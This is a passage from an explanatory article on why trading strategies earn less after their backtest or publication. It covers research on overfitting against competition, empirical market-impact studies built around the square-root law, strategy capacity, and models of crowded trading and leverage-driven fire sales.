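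| After the sample but before publication | 56 months | 0.432% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.245% | 58% |

McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-point difference between the two falls to investors who learned of the predictor from the research and traded on it. They reason that an accidental pattern stops being profitable as soon as the original sample ends, so overfitting should have its full effect before publication. Some traders probably knew of the findings before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting and 32 points as a lower limit on the effect of publication.

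They also found signs that investors had started trading on the predictors. One was a change in short interest, the share of a company's stock that short sellers have borrowed and sold. During the original sample, short interest was 0.143 percentage points higher in the stocks that a strategy based on a predictor would sell than in those it would buy. After publication, the gap was about three times as large. Trading volume in the stocks also rose.

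The way the portfolios moved together also changed after publication. Before publication, a predictor's returns moved by about 0.75% for each 1% move in the returns of other unpublished predictors, and had no relation to those of published ones. After publication this reversed, and its returns moved by about 0.64% for each 1% move in the published group. Overfitting can't easily explain that change, but we would expect it if the same funds were trading all the published portfolios.

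The size of the publication effect is much less certain than its existence. The standard error on the 26% fall is about 13 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 52%. Simple averages across predictors give falls of 31% before publication and 55% after, a difference of 24 points. When McLean and Pontiff also removed anything that affected all the predictors in a given month, such as a general decline in trading costs, the falls were 31% and 53%, a difference of about 22 points.

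The year-by-year results don't fit the explanation neatly either. Returns did not fall in the first 12 months after the original sample ended, when overfitting should already have had its full effect. Monthly returns then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points and stayed at about that level until two years after publication. They fell again in the third and fourth years after publication. That could mean investors took time to read the research and raise money, but McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

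Results also varied among individual predictors. Stock momentum became more profitable after a famous 1993 paper on it, while index funds based on published findings about small companies and cheap stocks did not beat the market after adjusting for risk.

### Overfitting or competition

McLean and Pontiff had no comparison group of similar unpublished strategies. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, created one by searching about 29,000 accounting ratios for any that seemed to predict returns. They had a computer generate the ratios without using economic theory, by dividing one item in company accounts by another, or the yearly change in one item by the previous year's value of another.

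For each of 199 published predictors, the researchers selected the ratios whose average return was more than two standard errors from zero over the original study's sample years. This gave about 6,000 data-mined strategies per published predictor. They scaled every strategy to earn 1% a month in the original sample, then measured its return afterwards.

The published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the data-mined strategies kept 51%. If publication were the main reason for falling returns, the published predictors should have lost more.

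This is a serious problem for the claim that publication took 32 points off predictors' returns, but it does not rule out competition as a cause of the decline. The data-mined strategies covered similar themes to published research. Chen and colleagues list the 20 accounting items that worked best from 1963 to 1980, and all of them fit topics that researchers wrote about, mostly much later, such as corporate investment and share issuance. A fund trading on a published predictor would therefore move the prices of many stocks in the data-mined portfolios too. Funds could also have searched the same accounting data without waiting for academics.

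The similarity also doesn't mean that the published predictors were mostly luck. Chen and colleagues built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying stocks whose tickers start with A and shorting those that start with B. The ones with impressive records in the original samples earned about nothing afterwards, as strategies chosen purely by luck should. The accounting ratios lost only half their returns.

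The timing of the decline is the best evidence against overfitting as the main cause. For the 20 accounting items that worked best from 1963 to 1980, returns from 1981 to 2004 were on average no lower than before. From 2005 to 2022 they were about 60% lower. If these patterns had been accidents of the 1960s and 1970s, they would have stopped working in 1981. However, these items were less prone to overfitting than a typical strategy, because they were the strongest in a very large search and each result is an average over up to 65 ratios.

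The published predictors show a similar break. When Chen and colleagues allowed for lower returns after 2004, the fall at the end of the original sample disappeared for predictors not originally explained as a reward for risk. They estimated a gain of 0.7% of the original return, with a standard error of 14.5 percentage points, so a fall of a quarter is still possible. After 2004, returns were lower by about 60% of their original level. They cite earlier work that attributes this decline to the internet and to investors learning from academic research. Both would have made it easier for funds to find and trade on the same patterns.

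If a predictor's stocks earn more because they are riskier, investors who read about it have no reason to trade the extra return away. Yet the 36 predictors explained by risk in their original papers lost about 71% of their returns, compared with 42% for the others. The difference is only marginally significant, but Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers had either mistaken mispricing for risk or identified risks that did not last.

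Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found more support for overfitting as an explanation. They rebuilt 72 published predictors and studied the 60 with a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original sample. After publication, the ratios fell by 43% on average. They also tested which characteristics of a predictor, known in advance, were associated with a larger fall.

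Several signs of overfitting were associated with worse performance after publication. Predictors that took more than two operations to calculate kept about 43% of their Sharpe ratio, while simpler ones kept about 92%, though only 15 predictors were that simple. This agrees with the result for complex bank strategies. Predictors also did worse if their original results depended heavily on a few stocks. The researchers measured this dependence by removing the most profitable 0.1% of positions each month and recalculating the Sharpe ratio.

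Falck and colleagues found that publication year and signs of overfitting together explained 45% of the variation between predictors in how far performance fell. Adding measures of competition raised this only to 47%. Performance did fall further for predictors that favour big companies, as would be expected if competition were responsible, because those predictors are cheaper to trade with a lot of money.

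That comparison is less decisive than it seems, because publication year provides most of the explanatory power and explains 30% of the variation by itself. The fall was about 5 percentage points larger for each year later that a predictor was published. Falck and colleagues point out that this fits either explanation, since researchers may have run out of real patterns to find, or hedge funds may have become quicker to exploit new research.

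The break after 2004 suggests a third possibility. The data in the main test end in 2014, so a predictor published in 1990 had many good years after publication, while one published in 2006 had none. The publication year may therefore partly measure how much of a predictor's later history fell in the bad years, rather than anything about the predictor itself.

Falck and colleagues found that returns began to drop about a year and a half before publication, when early drafts were circulating. Returns fell so quickly that they doubt new money could have caused the drop. McLean and Pontiff estimated a slower decline that continued for several years after publication. The two studies used different predictors and measured returns over time differently, and neither recorded when funds began trading on them.

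### Evidence from other countries

An accidental pattern in US data should not appear in other countries, so testing on foreign markets is another way to detect overfitting. Falck and colleagues tested their predictors on groups of stocks in eight markets outside the US, mostly from 2002 to 2018. On average, the median predictor kept only 11% of its original Sharpe ratio.

Most of that drop occurs because a portfolio with fewer stocks is less diversified, so the same pattern produces a lower Sharpe ratio. The US data covered thousands of companies, while the British group had 100. If Sharpe ratios grow with the square root of the number of stocks, the share of the Sharpe ratio that predictors kept abroad rises from 11% to 41%. Another adjustment, which assumes that some risk remains however many stocks the portfolio holds, gives 73%. For Britain, the share is 8% before adjustment, 53% with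 the first adjustment and 178% with the second. The result therefore depends mainly on the choice of adjustment. Foreign investors could also have learned about most of the predictors from US research by the years the test covers.

Liu cites a larger test by Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) of 153 predictors in 93 countries. Most of the predictors also worked outside the original samples, which would be very unlikely if most published results were due to luck.

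### Dividing the shortfall among the four causes

The table compares the main results and lists whose trading could have affected the later prices.

| Strategies | Fall after the backtest or original sample | Whose trading could affect later prices |
|---|---|---|
| Bank strategies (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez) | Median Sharpe ratio fall of 73% | Rivals, and those who traded the strategy itself |
| Bank strategies (Liu) | Average return down by about 76% in the first year | Rivals, and those who traded the strategy itself |
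| Published predictors (McLean and Pontiff) | Return down by 58% after publication | Readers of the research and other rivals |
| Published predictors (Chen and colleagues) | Return down by 47% | Readers of the research and other rivals |
| Data-mined strategies (Chen and colleagues) | Return down by 49% | Rivals with similar strategies |
| Published predictors (Falck and colleagues) | Sharpe ratio down by 43% after publication | Readers of the research and other rivals |

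The performance of the banks' strategies fell more after their backtests than that of the academics' strategies, but most of the difference could be due to the years in which the strategies ran, rather than to banks overfitting more. The banks' live results came almost entirely from after 2004, when published predictors were also earning about 60% less than in their original samples. The comparison is rough because the bank strategies traded currencies, bonds and commodities as well as shares.

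Selection clearly contributed to the shortfalls, which were larger for strategies that had been backtested more or were more complex. Neither difference should matter much if only the market had changed. For published predictors, McLean and Pontiff's limit of 26% is a reasonable estimate of the largest likely effect of selection, although their margin of error allows for more. The bank strategies have no comparable limit, because nobody outside the banks knows how many versions the banks tried.

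The effects of changed market conditions and other traders' reactions are even harder to separate. Cheaper computers and lower trading costs changed the market for everyone and also let more funds compete for the same profits. The rise in short interest is the most direct evidence that competitors were trading on the predictors, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in returns those competitors caused.

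The effect of a strategy's own orders is almost entirely missing from these records. Researchers calculated the returns on published predictors from recorded prices, without placing any orders. In the two bank studies, banks and their clients traded the strategies, so their orders may have affected the prices used to calculate the live returns. But Liu's data leave out trading costs and the amounts invested, so that effect can't be identified.

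Trading costs could easily wipe out the returns that remained. The simple average return on McLean and Pontiff's predictors after publication was 0.264% a month, before costs. Suppose a fund holds $1 million of stocks, has sold another $1 million short, and replaces a quarter of each side every month. Counting both purchases and sales, it trades $1 million a month, and it would earn an average of $2,640 before costs. It would earn nothing after costs if its orders cost an average of 0.264% of the amount traded, including their effect on prices.

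## How much real orders move prices

Whether a published predictor still makes money depends partly on how far a fund's own orders move prices. Researchers have measured this with records of real orders from exchanges, brokers and a few investment firms, and they usually state the results in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The break-even cost for McLean and Pontiff's predictors is 26.4 basis points, or 0.264%.

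### Linear models and an early test

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a market in which an insider knows what an asset is worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers quote prices and trade with both. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* explains that the market makers see only the total volume of orders, so they cannot tell which orders came from the insider. They raise the price in proportion to net buying and lower it in proportion to net selling.

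Economists call the slope of this relationship Kyle's lambda. With one round of trading it is

λ = *s* / (2*u*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the asset's value, given what the market makers know, and *u* is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders. If *s* is $2 and *u* is 100,000 shares, an order for 1,000 shares raises the price by one cent and an order for 4,000 raises it by four. A noise trader's order moves the price as far as an insider's order of the same size, because the market makers can't distinguish them.

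Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, considered a trader who has to sell a large holding before a deadline. They divided impact into two parts. Temporary impact lowers the price the trader receives during one short interval and then disappears. Permanent impact lowers the market price itself, at least until the trader has finished, so it also reduces the proceeds of every later sale. If the trader sells *n*ₖ shares in interval *k*, which lasts for a time τ, then

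- market price: *S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + σ√τ ξₖ − τ*g*(*n*ₖ/τ)
- price received: *S*ₖ₋₁ − *h*(*n*ₖ/τ)

Here *g* and *h* are the permanent and temporary impact at each rate of selling, σ is volatility, and ξₖ is random noise.

Suppose temporary impact is one cent per share for every 1,000 shares sold in an interval. Selling 10,000 shares in one interval costs ten cents a share, or $1,000, while selling 5,000 in each of two intervals costs $500 in total. But the price may fall for other reasons while the trader waits, so the cheaper schedule is riskier. The model treats those other price movements as independent of the trader's orders.

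*Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005) fitted a version of this model to orders in US stocks that Citigroup handled from December 2001 to June 2003. It used 29,509 of the 682,562 orders, all in large companies and each for at least 0.25% of the stock's average daily volume. Permanent impact was roughly proportional to order size. Temporary impact was proportional to the trading rate raised to the power 0.6, so doubling the rate increased it by about 52%. In the fitted model, buying 10% of a day's volume in IBM costs an average of 18 basis points over half a day and 32 over a tenth of a day.

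The model explained less than 1% of the variation between orders, because ordinary price movements during an order are much larger than the order's impact. The average order cost 4 basis points, but individual orders ranged from a gain of 374 basis points to a loss of 355. Judging by the spread of the middle half of the results, a firm would need at least 500 such orders to reduce the standard error of its average cost to one basis point.

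### The square-root law

Many other studies describe impact with a single formula, the square-root law:

*I* = *Y* × σ × √(*Q* / *V*)

*I* is the average price change between the start and end of a metaorder, *Q* is the metaorder's size, *V* is the stock's daily volume, σ is its daily volatility, and *Y* is a constant. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2022) puts *Y* at about 0.5 for US stocks.

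If *Y* is 1 and σ is 2%, an order for 1% of daily volume moves the price by 20 basis points, and an order four times as large moves it by 40. With linear impact, the larger order would move it by 80. Because of the square root, the second half of an order adds only about 41% as much impact as the first half. The square root also means that small orders move prices further than traders once expected. Bouchaud recalls a belief from the 1980s that trading 2% of a day's volume would move the price by perhaps one basis point, whereas the formula gives 28.

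The formula does not include the time an order takes. Over a longer period the market trades more shares, so the order is a smaller fraction of the volume, but volatility over the period is also higher, and the two effects cancel. This conflicts with the Citigroup results, in which faster orders cost more. That may be partly because the law does not cover very fast orders. For example, buying 10% of IBM's daily volume in a tenth of a day means buying as many shares as the whole market normally trades in that time.

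*Market Impact* (Said, 2022) lists nine studies of stocks, futures, options and Bitcoin in which price impact grows with order size raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.6. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) explains that researchers can't get suitable data on metaorders from public records. They have often had to rely on whichever fund or broker would share its orders, and its trades might not be typical.

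### Every account in Tokyo

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, avoided this problem by using records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. The records identify the server that sent each order, so Sato and Kanazawa could reconstruct individual trading desks. They treated consecutive market orders from one desk in the same direction as one metaorder. The exchange updated its trading system in 2015, so they analysed the periods before and after separately. This gave them 2,299 stock samples, each with more than 100,000 metaorders.

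The average exponent was 0.489, slightly below the square-root law's 0.5. To test whether the difference was real, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that followed the law exactly. Their method gave 0.489 on those prices too, so the difference came from the method. The corrected average is 0.500, with a standard error of 0.002.

They conclude that the exponent is one half for every liquid stock on the exchange. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.071 across real stocks and 0.062 across simulated ones, so the true exponents could differ by about 0.035, which is too little to matter much for trading costs. Across 1,293 individual traders the average exponent was 0.493, and correcting it in the same way would lower it to about 0.47.

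These results contradict two well-known theories in which the exponent depends on how common very large metaorders are. The frequency of large metaorders differed between stocks, but Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between that frequency and the exponent.

The constant *Y* is a bigger source of uncertainty for a firm estimating its own costs. It averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders.

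### What happens after each small order

Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, used the Tokyo records to study child orders, the smaller orders that make up a metaorder. They found two square-root effects. A child order for *q* shares moves the price by an amount proportional to √*q*, and this impact then fades in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the time since the order. After *N* equal child orders sent at regular intervals, the total impact is roughly proportional to

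√*q* × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√*N*) ≈ 2√(*qN*) = 2√*Q*

The law for metaorders therefore follows from what happens to each child order.

Much of a child order's impact comes after the trade, where market replay would miss it. Many orders are smaller than the number of shares waiting at the best price, so they leave the price unchanged at first, but it moves soon afterwards by an amount roughly proportional to √*q*. One reason is that traders whose sell offers have just filled tend to ask for more next time. The more cautious ones raise their price by over 2% of the stock's daily volatility after the first fill, and by less after later ones.

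Maitrier and colleagues suggest that market makers pass the shares among themselves until the price reaches a level at which a longer-term investor will trade. Suppose the number of shares that such investors would sell at each price rises in proportion to its distance from the current price, with slope Γ. For them to sell *q* shares in total, the price has to rise by *d*, where Γ*d*²/2 = *q*, so *d* = √(2*q*/Γ).

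They also tested whether impact depends on who is trading. They randomly reassigned trader identities among the market orders, without changing the orders or prices, and built artificial metaorders from the new identities. The impact of these metaorders followed the same square-root curve. From this, they conclude that impact is essentially mechanical, meaning it comes from the trade itself and not from the information behind it.

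The test is good evidence against theories in which the market detects that a particular trader has started a metaorder. It is weaker evidence against Kyle's explanation, because Kyle's market makers can't identify traders, so they respond to every order in the same way. A stronger objection to Kyle's model is that it predicts linear impact. The dispute matters less for a backtest, because in both accounts an order with no information behind it still moves the price.

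Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for the square-root impact law, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2025). *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) derives the law from the observation that prices move approximately like a random walk. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this derivation assumes a metaorder's average impact is about as large as the typical random price fluctuation over the same trades, which need not be true.

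### Apple without trader identities

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, looked for the law in the Nasdaq order feed for Apple over 178 trading days, from December 2024 to August 2025. The feed doesn't identify traders, so Vasaikar inferred metaorders from periods of at least a minute in which either buying or selling dominated. The main estimate used 1,012 inferred metaorders from the first 20 days. With the exponent fixed at one half, the constant was 0.69. When the exponent could vary, the estimate was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This interval excludes linear impact but is much wider than the Tokyo interval.

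A period of heavy buying may contain orders from many traders, which makes each inferred metaorder too large, so Vasaikar also gives a corrected constant of 0.34. The average impacts in the main estimate range only from 2.6% to 5.6% of daily volatility. These correspond, under the fitted formula, to orders for about 0.14% to 0.66% of daily volume, so the study provides little information about larger orders.

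The price moved in the same direction as the dominant orders in 86% of cases, far more often than by chance. However, good news about Apple could cause both the buying and the price rise.

### Separating impact from forecasts

The same problem affects studies that can identify the traders, because traders usually buy when they expect a rise. Suppose a fund's orders push prices up by an average of 20 basis points, and it forecasts well enough that prices would have risen by an average of 10 anyway while it was buying. Its records will show an average rise of 30. More data will not correct this overestimate, because the fund tends to buy before rises and sell before falls, so the price movements it predicts do not average out as random ones do.

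*Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets* (Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu, 2025) reports a median exponent of 0.45 in ordinary trading, based on public data on US stocks from 2012 to 2021. The paper cautions that unobserved factors may have affected both orders and prices.

A fund that knows how strong its own forecasts are can allow for them when it estimates impact. Bouchaud's employer, the hedge fund Capital Fund Management (CFM), has done this, and he reports that its estimates match the square-root law found elsewhere. In 2010 and 2011, CFM also sent purely random orders, which contain no forecast, so any average price change in their direction must be impact. Bouchaud reports that the short-term impact of these orders was indistinguishable from that of CFM's ordinary trades. This is the best evidence that orders themselves move prices, though CFM has not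 published the experiment.

Another approach is to study orders triggered by someone else's decision. In *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2012) looked at the first trades after clients put new money into funds that follow a benchmark. The client's deposit determined when the fund had to buy, and the benchmark left it little choice about what to buy. These trades cost the same as the manager's other trades. The researchers mainly wanted to check that the manager had not been picking stocks that were cheap to trade, but the result also suggests that short-term forecasts had little effect on the measured costs.

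### What a patient trader pays

The main part of the same paper covers $721 billion of trades by one investment manager in 19 stock markets from 1998 to 2011. On average, the price moved 12 basis points against the manager, or 19 when trades are weighted by size. Frazzini and colleagues conclude that real trading costs are less than a tenth of what earlier academic studies suggested. Their later paper, *Trading Costs* (2018), uses $1.7 trillion of trades and again finds costs about a tenth of earlier estimates. Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown* identifies the manager as AQR Capital Management, where Frazzini and Israel worked. AQR invests in several of the strategies the paper found profitable at large scale.

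At 12 basis points, the fund trading McLean and Pontiff's predictors would keep about $1,400 of its monthly $2,640. But many published predictors rely on small companies, and about 97% of AQR's trading by value was in large ones.

AQR also trades patiently. Its algorithms mostly place limit orders and wait for someone else to trade with them. Alpha Architect's *The Best Research Paper Ever Written on Trading Costs* notes that the buy orders are usually priced at or below the highest price other buyers are already offering. The algorithms also randomize the size and timing of child orders. The sample excludes high-frequency trading, which can't wait this way.

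These costs are about what the square-root law predicts. The price follows a square-root curve while a metaorder is running, so the average price paid includes two thirds of the final impact (the average of √*x* between 0 and 1 is 2/3). AQR's average order was 1.2% of daily volume. With daily volatility of 2% and a constant between 0.5 and 1, such an order would cost 7 to 15 basis points.

Public data can give similar figures. Goyal and colleagues report that AQR's costs were 9.3 basis points for an order of 1% of daily volume. Their own model gives about 9 basis points for large companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

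Other investors seem to pay more than AQR. *Mutual Fund Trading Costs* (Busse, Chordia and colleagues, 2017) estimates that actively managed US stock funds spend 0.75% of their assets a year on trading. At AQR's average of 12 basis points per dollar traded, a fund would have to trade more than six times its assets every year to spend that much. Using AQR's average in another investor's backtest therefore risks understating costs.

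### A capacity calculation

The square-root law also gives an estimate of a strategy's capacity. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a stock with a daily volatility of 2% will rise by 30 basis points, and that *Y* is 1. Assume the algorithm can later sell at the predicted price at no cost, so only its purchases affect the result.

If it buys a fraction *f* of the daily volume, its final impact is 200√*f* basis points and its average cost is two thirds of that. Its profit, as a multiple of the value of daily volume, is

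*f* × (30 − 133.3√*f*) basis points

The table shows the results for a stock with a daily volume of $100 million.

| Share of daily volume | Average impact cost (basis points) | Profit if prices don't respond | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.7 | $750 | $583 |
| 1% | 13.3 | $3,000 | $1,667 |
| 2.25% | 20.0 | $6,750 | $2,250 |
| 4% | 26.7 | $12,000 | $1,333 |
| 5.06% | 30.0 | $15,188 | $0 |
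| 9% | 40.0 | $27,000 | −$9,000 |

Profit peaks when the order is 2.25% of daily volume. At that point the order has pushed the price up by 30 basis points, the full predicted rise, so buying another share would gain nothing. Profit falls to zero at about 5.1%, which is the strategy's capacity. A backtest that ignores impact would show profit increasing with order size without limit.

Capacity is proportional to the square of the predicted rise divided by *Y*σ, so small errors in either can change the estimate substantially. With the average Tokyo constant of 0.84, capacity would be about 7.1% of daily volume. If the predicted rise were only 15 basis points, it would be 1.3%. If a strategy's backtested edge is twice its true edge because it was selected from many backtests, its capacity is a quarter of what its developer expects.

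Estimates for whole strategies vary widely for the same reason. Frazzini and colleagues put the capacity of a US momentum strategy at $52 billion. Goyal and colleagues put it at $1.8 billion for a different momentum portfolio in a later period, excluding the smallest companies. That portfolio earned 4.80% a year before costs, but only 0.15% with the smallest companies included, which leaves little to cover trading costs.

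Goyal and colleagues also estimate that investors could put $251 billion into a strategy of buying profitable companies and selling short unprofitable ones. They reached this figure by scaling up the costs of a $100 million portfolio, which assumes that the square-root law holds for orders about 2,500 times larger. They advise caution with orders above 5% of daily volume, because the data contain few of them.

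### Where the law stops applying

For very small orders, impact is closer to linear. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2018) studied 8 million US institutional trades and found a clear change from linear to square-root impact as order size increased.

For long metaorders, Maitrier and colleagues found that impact levelled off after about 50 child orders. They suggest that traders may only complete such metaorders when many shares are on offer, or that other traders notice the metaorder and send orders in the opposite direction. Under either explanation, a large order could still be expensive at other times. Almgren and colleagues limit their model to orders of up to about 10% of daily volume.

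Speed is a more serious limit. For the most liquid Tokyo stocks, the shares waiting at the best price amount to about 0.01% of daily volume. An order for 1% of daily volume, sent all at once, would need a hundred times that many shares. If the order is spread over an hour, other traders have time to add new offers. In a model by Kyle, Obizhaeva and a co-author, trading faster than the market's equilibrium rate produces flash crashes, which are sudden, very large price falls.

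Even a slow order depends on someone replacing the offers it uses up. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) simulated a market and changed one feature at a time. The exponent relating price impact to order size moved substantially away from one half only when traders stopped splitting their orders or when liquidity stopped being replenished. A firm's impact estimate from normal conditions is therefore unreliable on a day when market makers withdraw.

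Even when the law holds, the formula can also give the wrong answer if volatility or volume at the time of the order differs from what the firm assumed. For example, if the firm assumes a daily volatility of 2% and it rises to 6% with no change in volume, the impact will be three times what the firm expected.

### What an average cost leaves out

Many backtests subtract a fixed cost from every trade. If a firm measures a cost of 6.7 basis points on orders of 0.25% of daily volume and applies the same cost to an order of 9%, the backtest in the capacity example shows a profit of about $21,000 instead of a $9,000 loss. The square-root formula corrects this error but leaves the recorded prices unchanged.

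Suppose the algorithm buys whenever the price has risen by 30 basis points in an hour. In live trading, its most profitable order would raise the price by 30 basis points, which could trigger another purchase. A backtest with the square-root formula subtracts $4,500 for the first purchase but leaves the historical prices unchanged, so the order doesn't trigger a second one.

Measured impact includes other traders' usual reactions, such as asking for a higher price after a fill, but it is an average over many different orders, most of which were hard to attribute to anyone. A cost formula replaces the other traders' response *b*(*a*) with an average that depends only on order size. If an algorithm buys at the same time every morning, rivals can learn the pattern and buy first, which makes its costs higher than those of an equally large order they did not expect. Maitrier and colleagues observed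 that traders with larger metaorders wait longer between child orders, and they attribute this to the risk that market makers will detect them.

The formula also doesn't show whether other funds are trading on the same signal. Goyal and colleagues add the rest of the market's net buying to a fund's order before taking the square root, but they use historical data for that net buying. Suppose four funds in the capacity example each buy 2.25% of daily volume at the same time, and the price responds as it would to a single order for 9%. The price rises by 60 basis points, and each fund pays an average of 40 basis points in impact for a gain of 30. Each fund loses $2,250, although its backtest shows a profit of $2,250 after impact. Forced selling by several funds at once is likewise more expensive than any of them would expect from its own orders.

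## Models of algorithms that react to one another

A cost formula fitted to past orders represents other traders' responses only as an average. Economists have also built models in which every trader follows an explicit rule, so they can calculate what happens when traders respond to each other. These models are far simpler than real markets, but they show step by step how strategies that each look sound in a backtest can lose money when several funds use them at the same time.

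### Competition for a known signal

Suppose a stock regularly rises by a fraction π on a particular day. Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, worked out what happens when traders buy just before the rise and sell at the end of it. In the model, a net order of size *c* moves the price by *c*/*D*, where *D* measures the market's liquidity. If nobody else changes their trading, the profit is

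*c* × (π − *c*/*D*)

The profit is highest when *c* = *D*π/2, which leaves half of the rise in place. A trader who ignores market impact and keeps reinvesting profits will end up with a position twice as large, which makes no profit. Farmer, who had worked as a trader, warns that even the best traders struggle to estimate the right size and can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

If *N* traders each choose the best size given the others' positions, each takes a position of *D*π/(*N* + 1) and the remaining rise is π/(*N* + 1). (The paper gives the remaining rise as π/*N*, but that would mean a single trader had no effect.) The table applies this to a rise of 30 basis points.

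| Traders | Remaining rise (basis points) | Each trader's profit, relative to a lone trader's | Combined profit, relative to a lone trader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 16% | 64% |
| 9 | 3 | 4% | 36% |
| 29 | 1 | 0.4% | 13% |

If nine traders agreed to share the lone trader's position, each would earn 11% of the lone trader's profit instead of 4%. Farmer compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma because each trader gains by trading more than the agreed share.

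The calculation assumes that traders know how many rivals they have. Stein (2009) argues in *Presidential Address* that they cannot know this for many "unanchored" strategies. A value investor has an anchor, an estimate of what the stock is worth, and stops buying when the price reaches it. A momentum trader buys because the price has risen, and can't easily tell whether news or other momentum traders pushed it up.

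Funds that don't know about one another trade too much. In the capacity example, four funds all lost money when each placed an order of the size that would be best for a single fund. In Farmer's model, two funds that each take the lone trader's best position, *D*π/2, remove the whole rise and earn nothing. With three funds, each loses exactly as much as a lone trader would have made.

### Forced selling by similar funds

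Losses can grow much faster when funds trade with borrowed money. A fund's leverage is its assets divided by its equity, the part that belongs to its investors. Take a fund with assets *A* that keeps its leverage at a target *L*, so its equity is *A*/*L*. If prices fall by a fraction *r*, the fund loses *rA*, and its smaller equity can support assets of only *A* − *LrA*. It still holds *A* − *rA*, so it must sell the difference:

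sales = (*L* − 1) × *r* × *A*

With *L* = 8 and assets of $1 billion, the fund starts with $125 million of equity. A 1% fall reduces its equity to $115 million, which supports $920 million of assets. The fund holds $990 million, so it sells $70 million.

Now suppose that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.05%. Selling $70 million lowers it by another 0.035%, which forces a second, smaller sale, and so on. If *N* identical funds hold the same asset, the total fall is

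*r* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *r* / (1 − *k*), where *k* = 0.035*N*

With one fund, the 1% shock grows to about 1.04%. With 20 funds, *k* is 0.7 and the shock grows to about 3.3%. With 30 funds, *k* is 1.05, so every round of selling is larger than the one before and the total has no limit.

None of these funds could discover the problem by backtesting its own strategy. A backtest on recorded prices shows a fall of 1%, and one that includes the fund's own impact shows 1.04%. All 20 funds could run the second test correctly and get the same answer, although together they would turn the 1% shock into a 3.3% fall. A fund could find this in historical data only if the data included a day when similar funds, with similar borrowing, had sold together.

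The formula overstates the largest falls because it assumes that each fund still has $1 billion of assets after every round of sales, even though a fund that has sold part of its portfolio has less left to sell. The last column of the table shows the fall recalculated round by round with this correction.

| Number of funds | Total fall, linear formula | Total fall if funds shrink as they sell |
|---|---|---|
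| 1 | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 28 | 50% | 5% |
| 30 | No limit | 6% |

The linear formula is therefore reliable only for small spirals. With 28 funds, it gives a fall of 50%, although a fall of 12.5% would already wipe out the funds' equity. Even with the correction, each of 30 funds loses about 40% of its equity after a 1% shock. Assuming linear impact may exaggerate large falls further, since measured impact grows with roughly the square root of order size.

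The example also assumes that funds respond to every small loss. *Fire sales forensics* (Cont and Wagalath, 2012) describes a fund with a maximum leverage instead of a fixed target. The fund holds $100 million of assets against $90 million of debt, a leverage of 10, and its maximum is 12, so it sells nothing until its assets have fallen by 1.8%. A 5% fall leaves it with $5 million of equity, enough to support $60 million of assets, so it has to sell $35 million. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) shows that leverage limits generally cause no sales until losses reach a threshold, and steadily growing sales beyond it.

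The danger can go unnoticed for a long time when funds are forced to sell only above a leverage threshold. If the 30 funds had a maximum leverage of 9 instead of a target of 8, a 1% fall would force no sales, and a price history with only falls smaller than about 1.6% would show no feedback. Beyond that point, each further 1% fall would force every fund to sell about $80 million, slightly more than under the fixed target.

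Forced selling can also make otherwise unrelated assets move together. Cont and Wagalath simulated a million price paths for assets with unrelated fundamental values and found that forced sales made their returns significantly correlated. Suppose each of the 30 funds in the worked example divides its money equally among three such assets, all as liquid as the original one. A 1% fall in one asset makes the funds sell some of all three, and the linear formula gives a fall of about 0.18% in each of the other two. A backtest that uses correlations from calm periods would therefore overstate how much diversification protects a fund.

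### When lenders and market makers pull back

Lenders often limit a trader's leverage by requiring a margin, the part of a position that the trader has to pay for with its own money, and they can raise it while prices are falling. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models a market in which speculators buy from customers who want to sell, and lenders set margins according to how volatile they expect the asset to be. The lenders can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers, so after a large fall they expect more volatility and demand a higher margin.

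In the paper's numerical example, the asset last traded at $130 and is now worth $120. In a simplified version, the margin per share is

2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × size of the price change)

This comes to about $30 if the price is $120 and $44 if it is $100. Speculators with $900 of capital can therefore hold about 30 shares at $120, but only 20 at $100, when the asset is a bargain.

As a result, the market in the full version has two stable prices, $120 and about $94, with the same underlying value and the same traders. At the higher price, margins are low enough for speculators to buy everything the customers want to sell. At the lower price, the speculators have too little capital to push the price back up. If they lose $150 elsewhere, the price of $120 is no longer possible and only a low price remains, so a small loss can cause a sudden, large fall.

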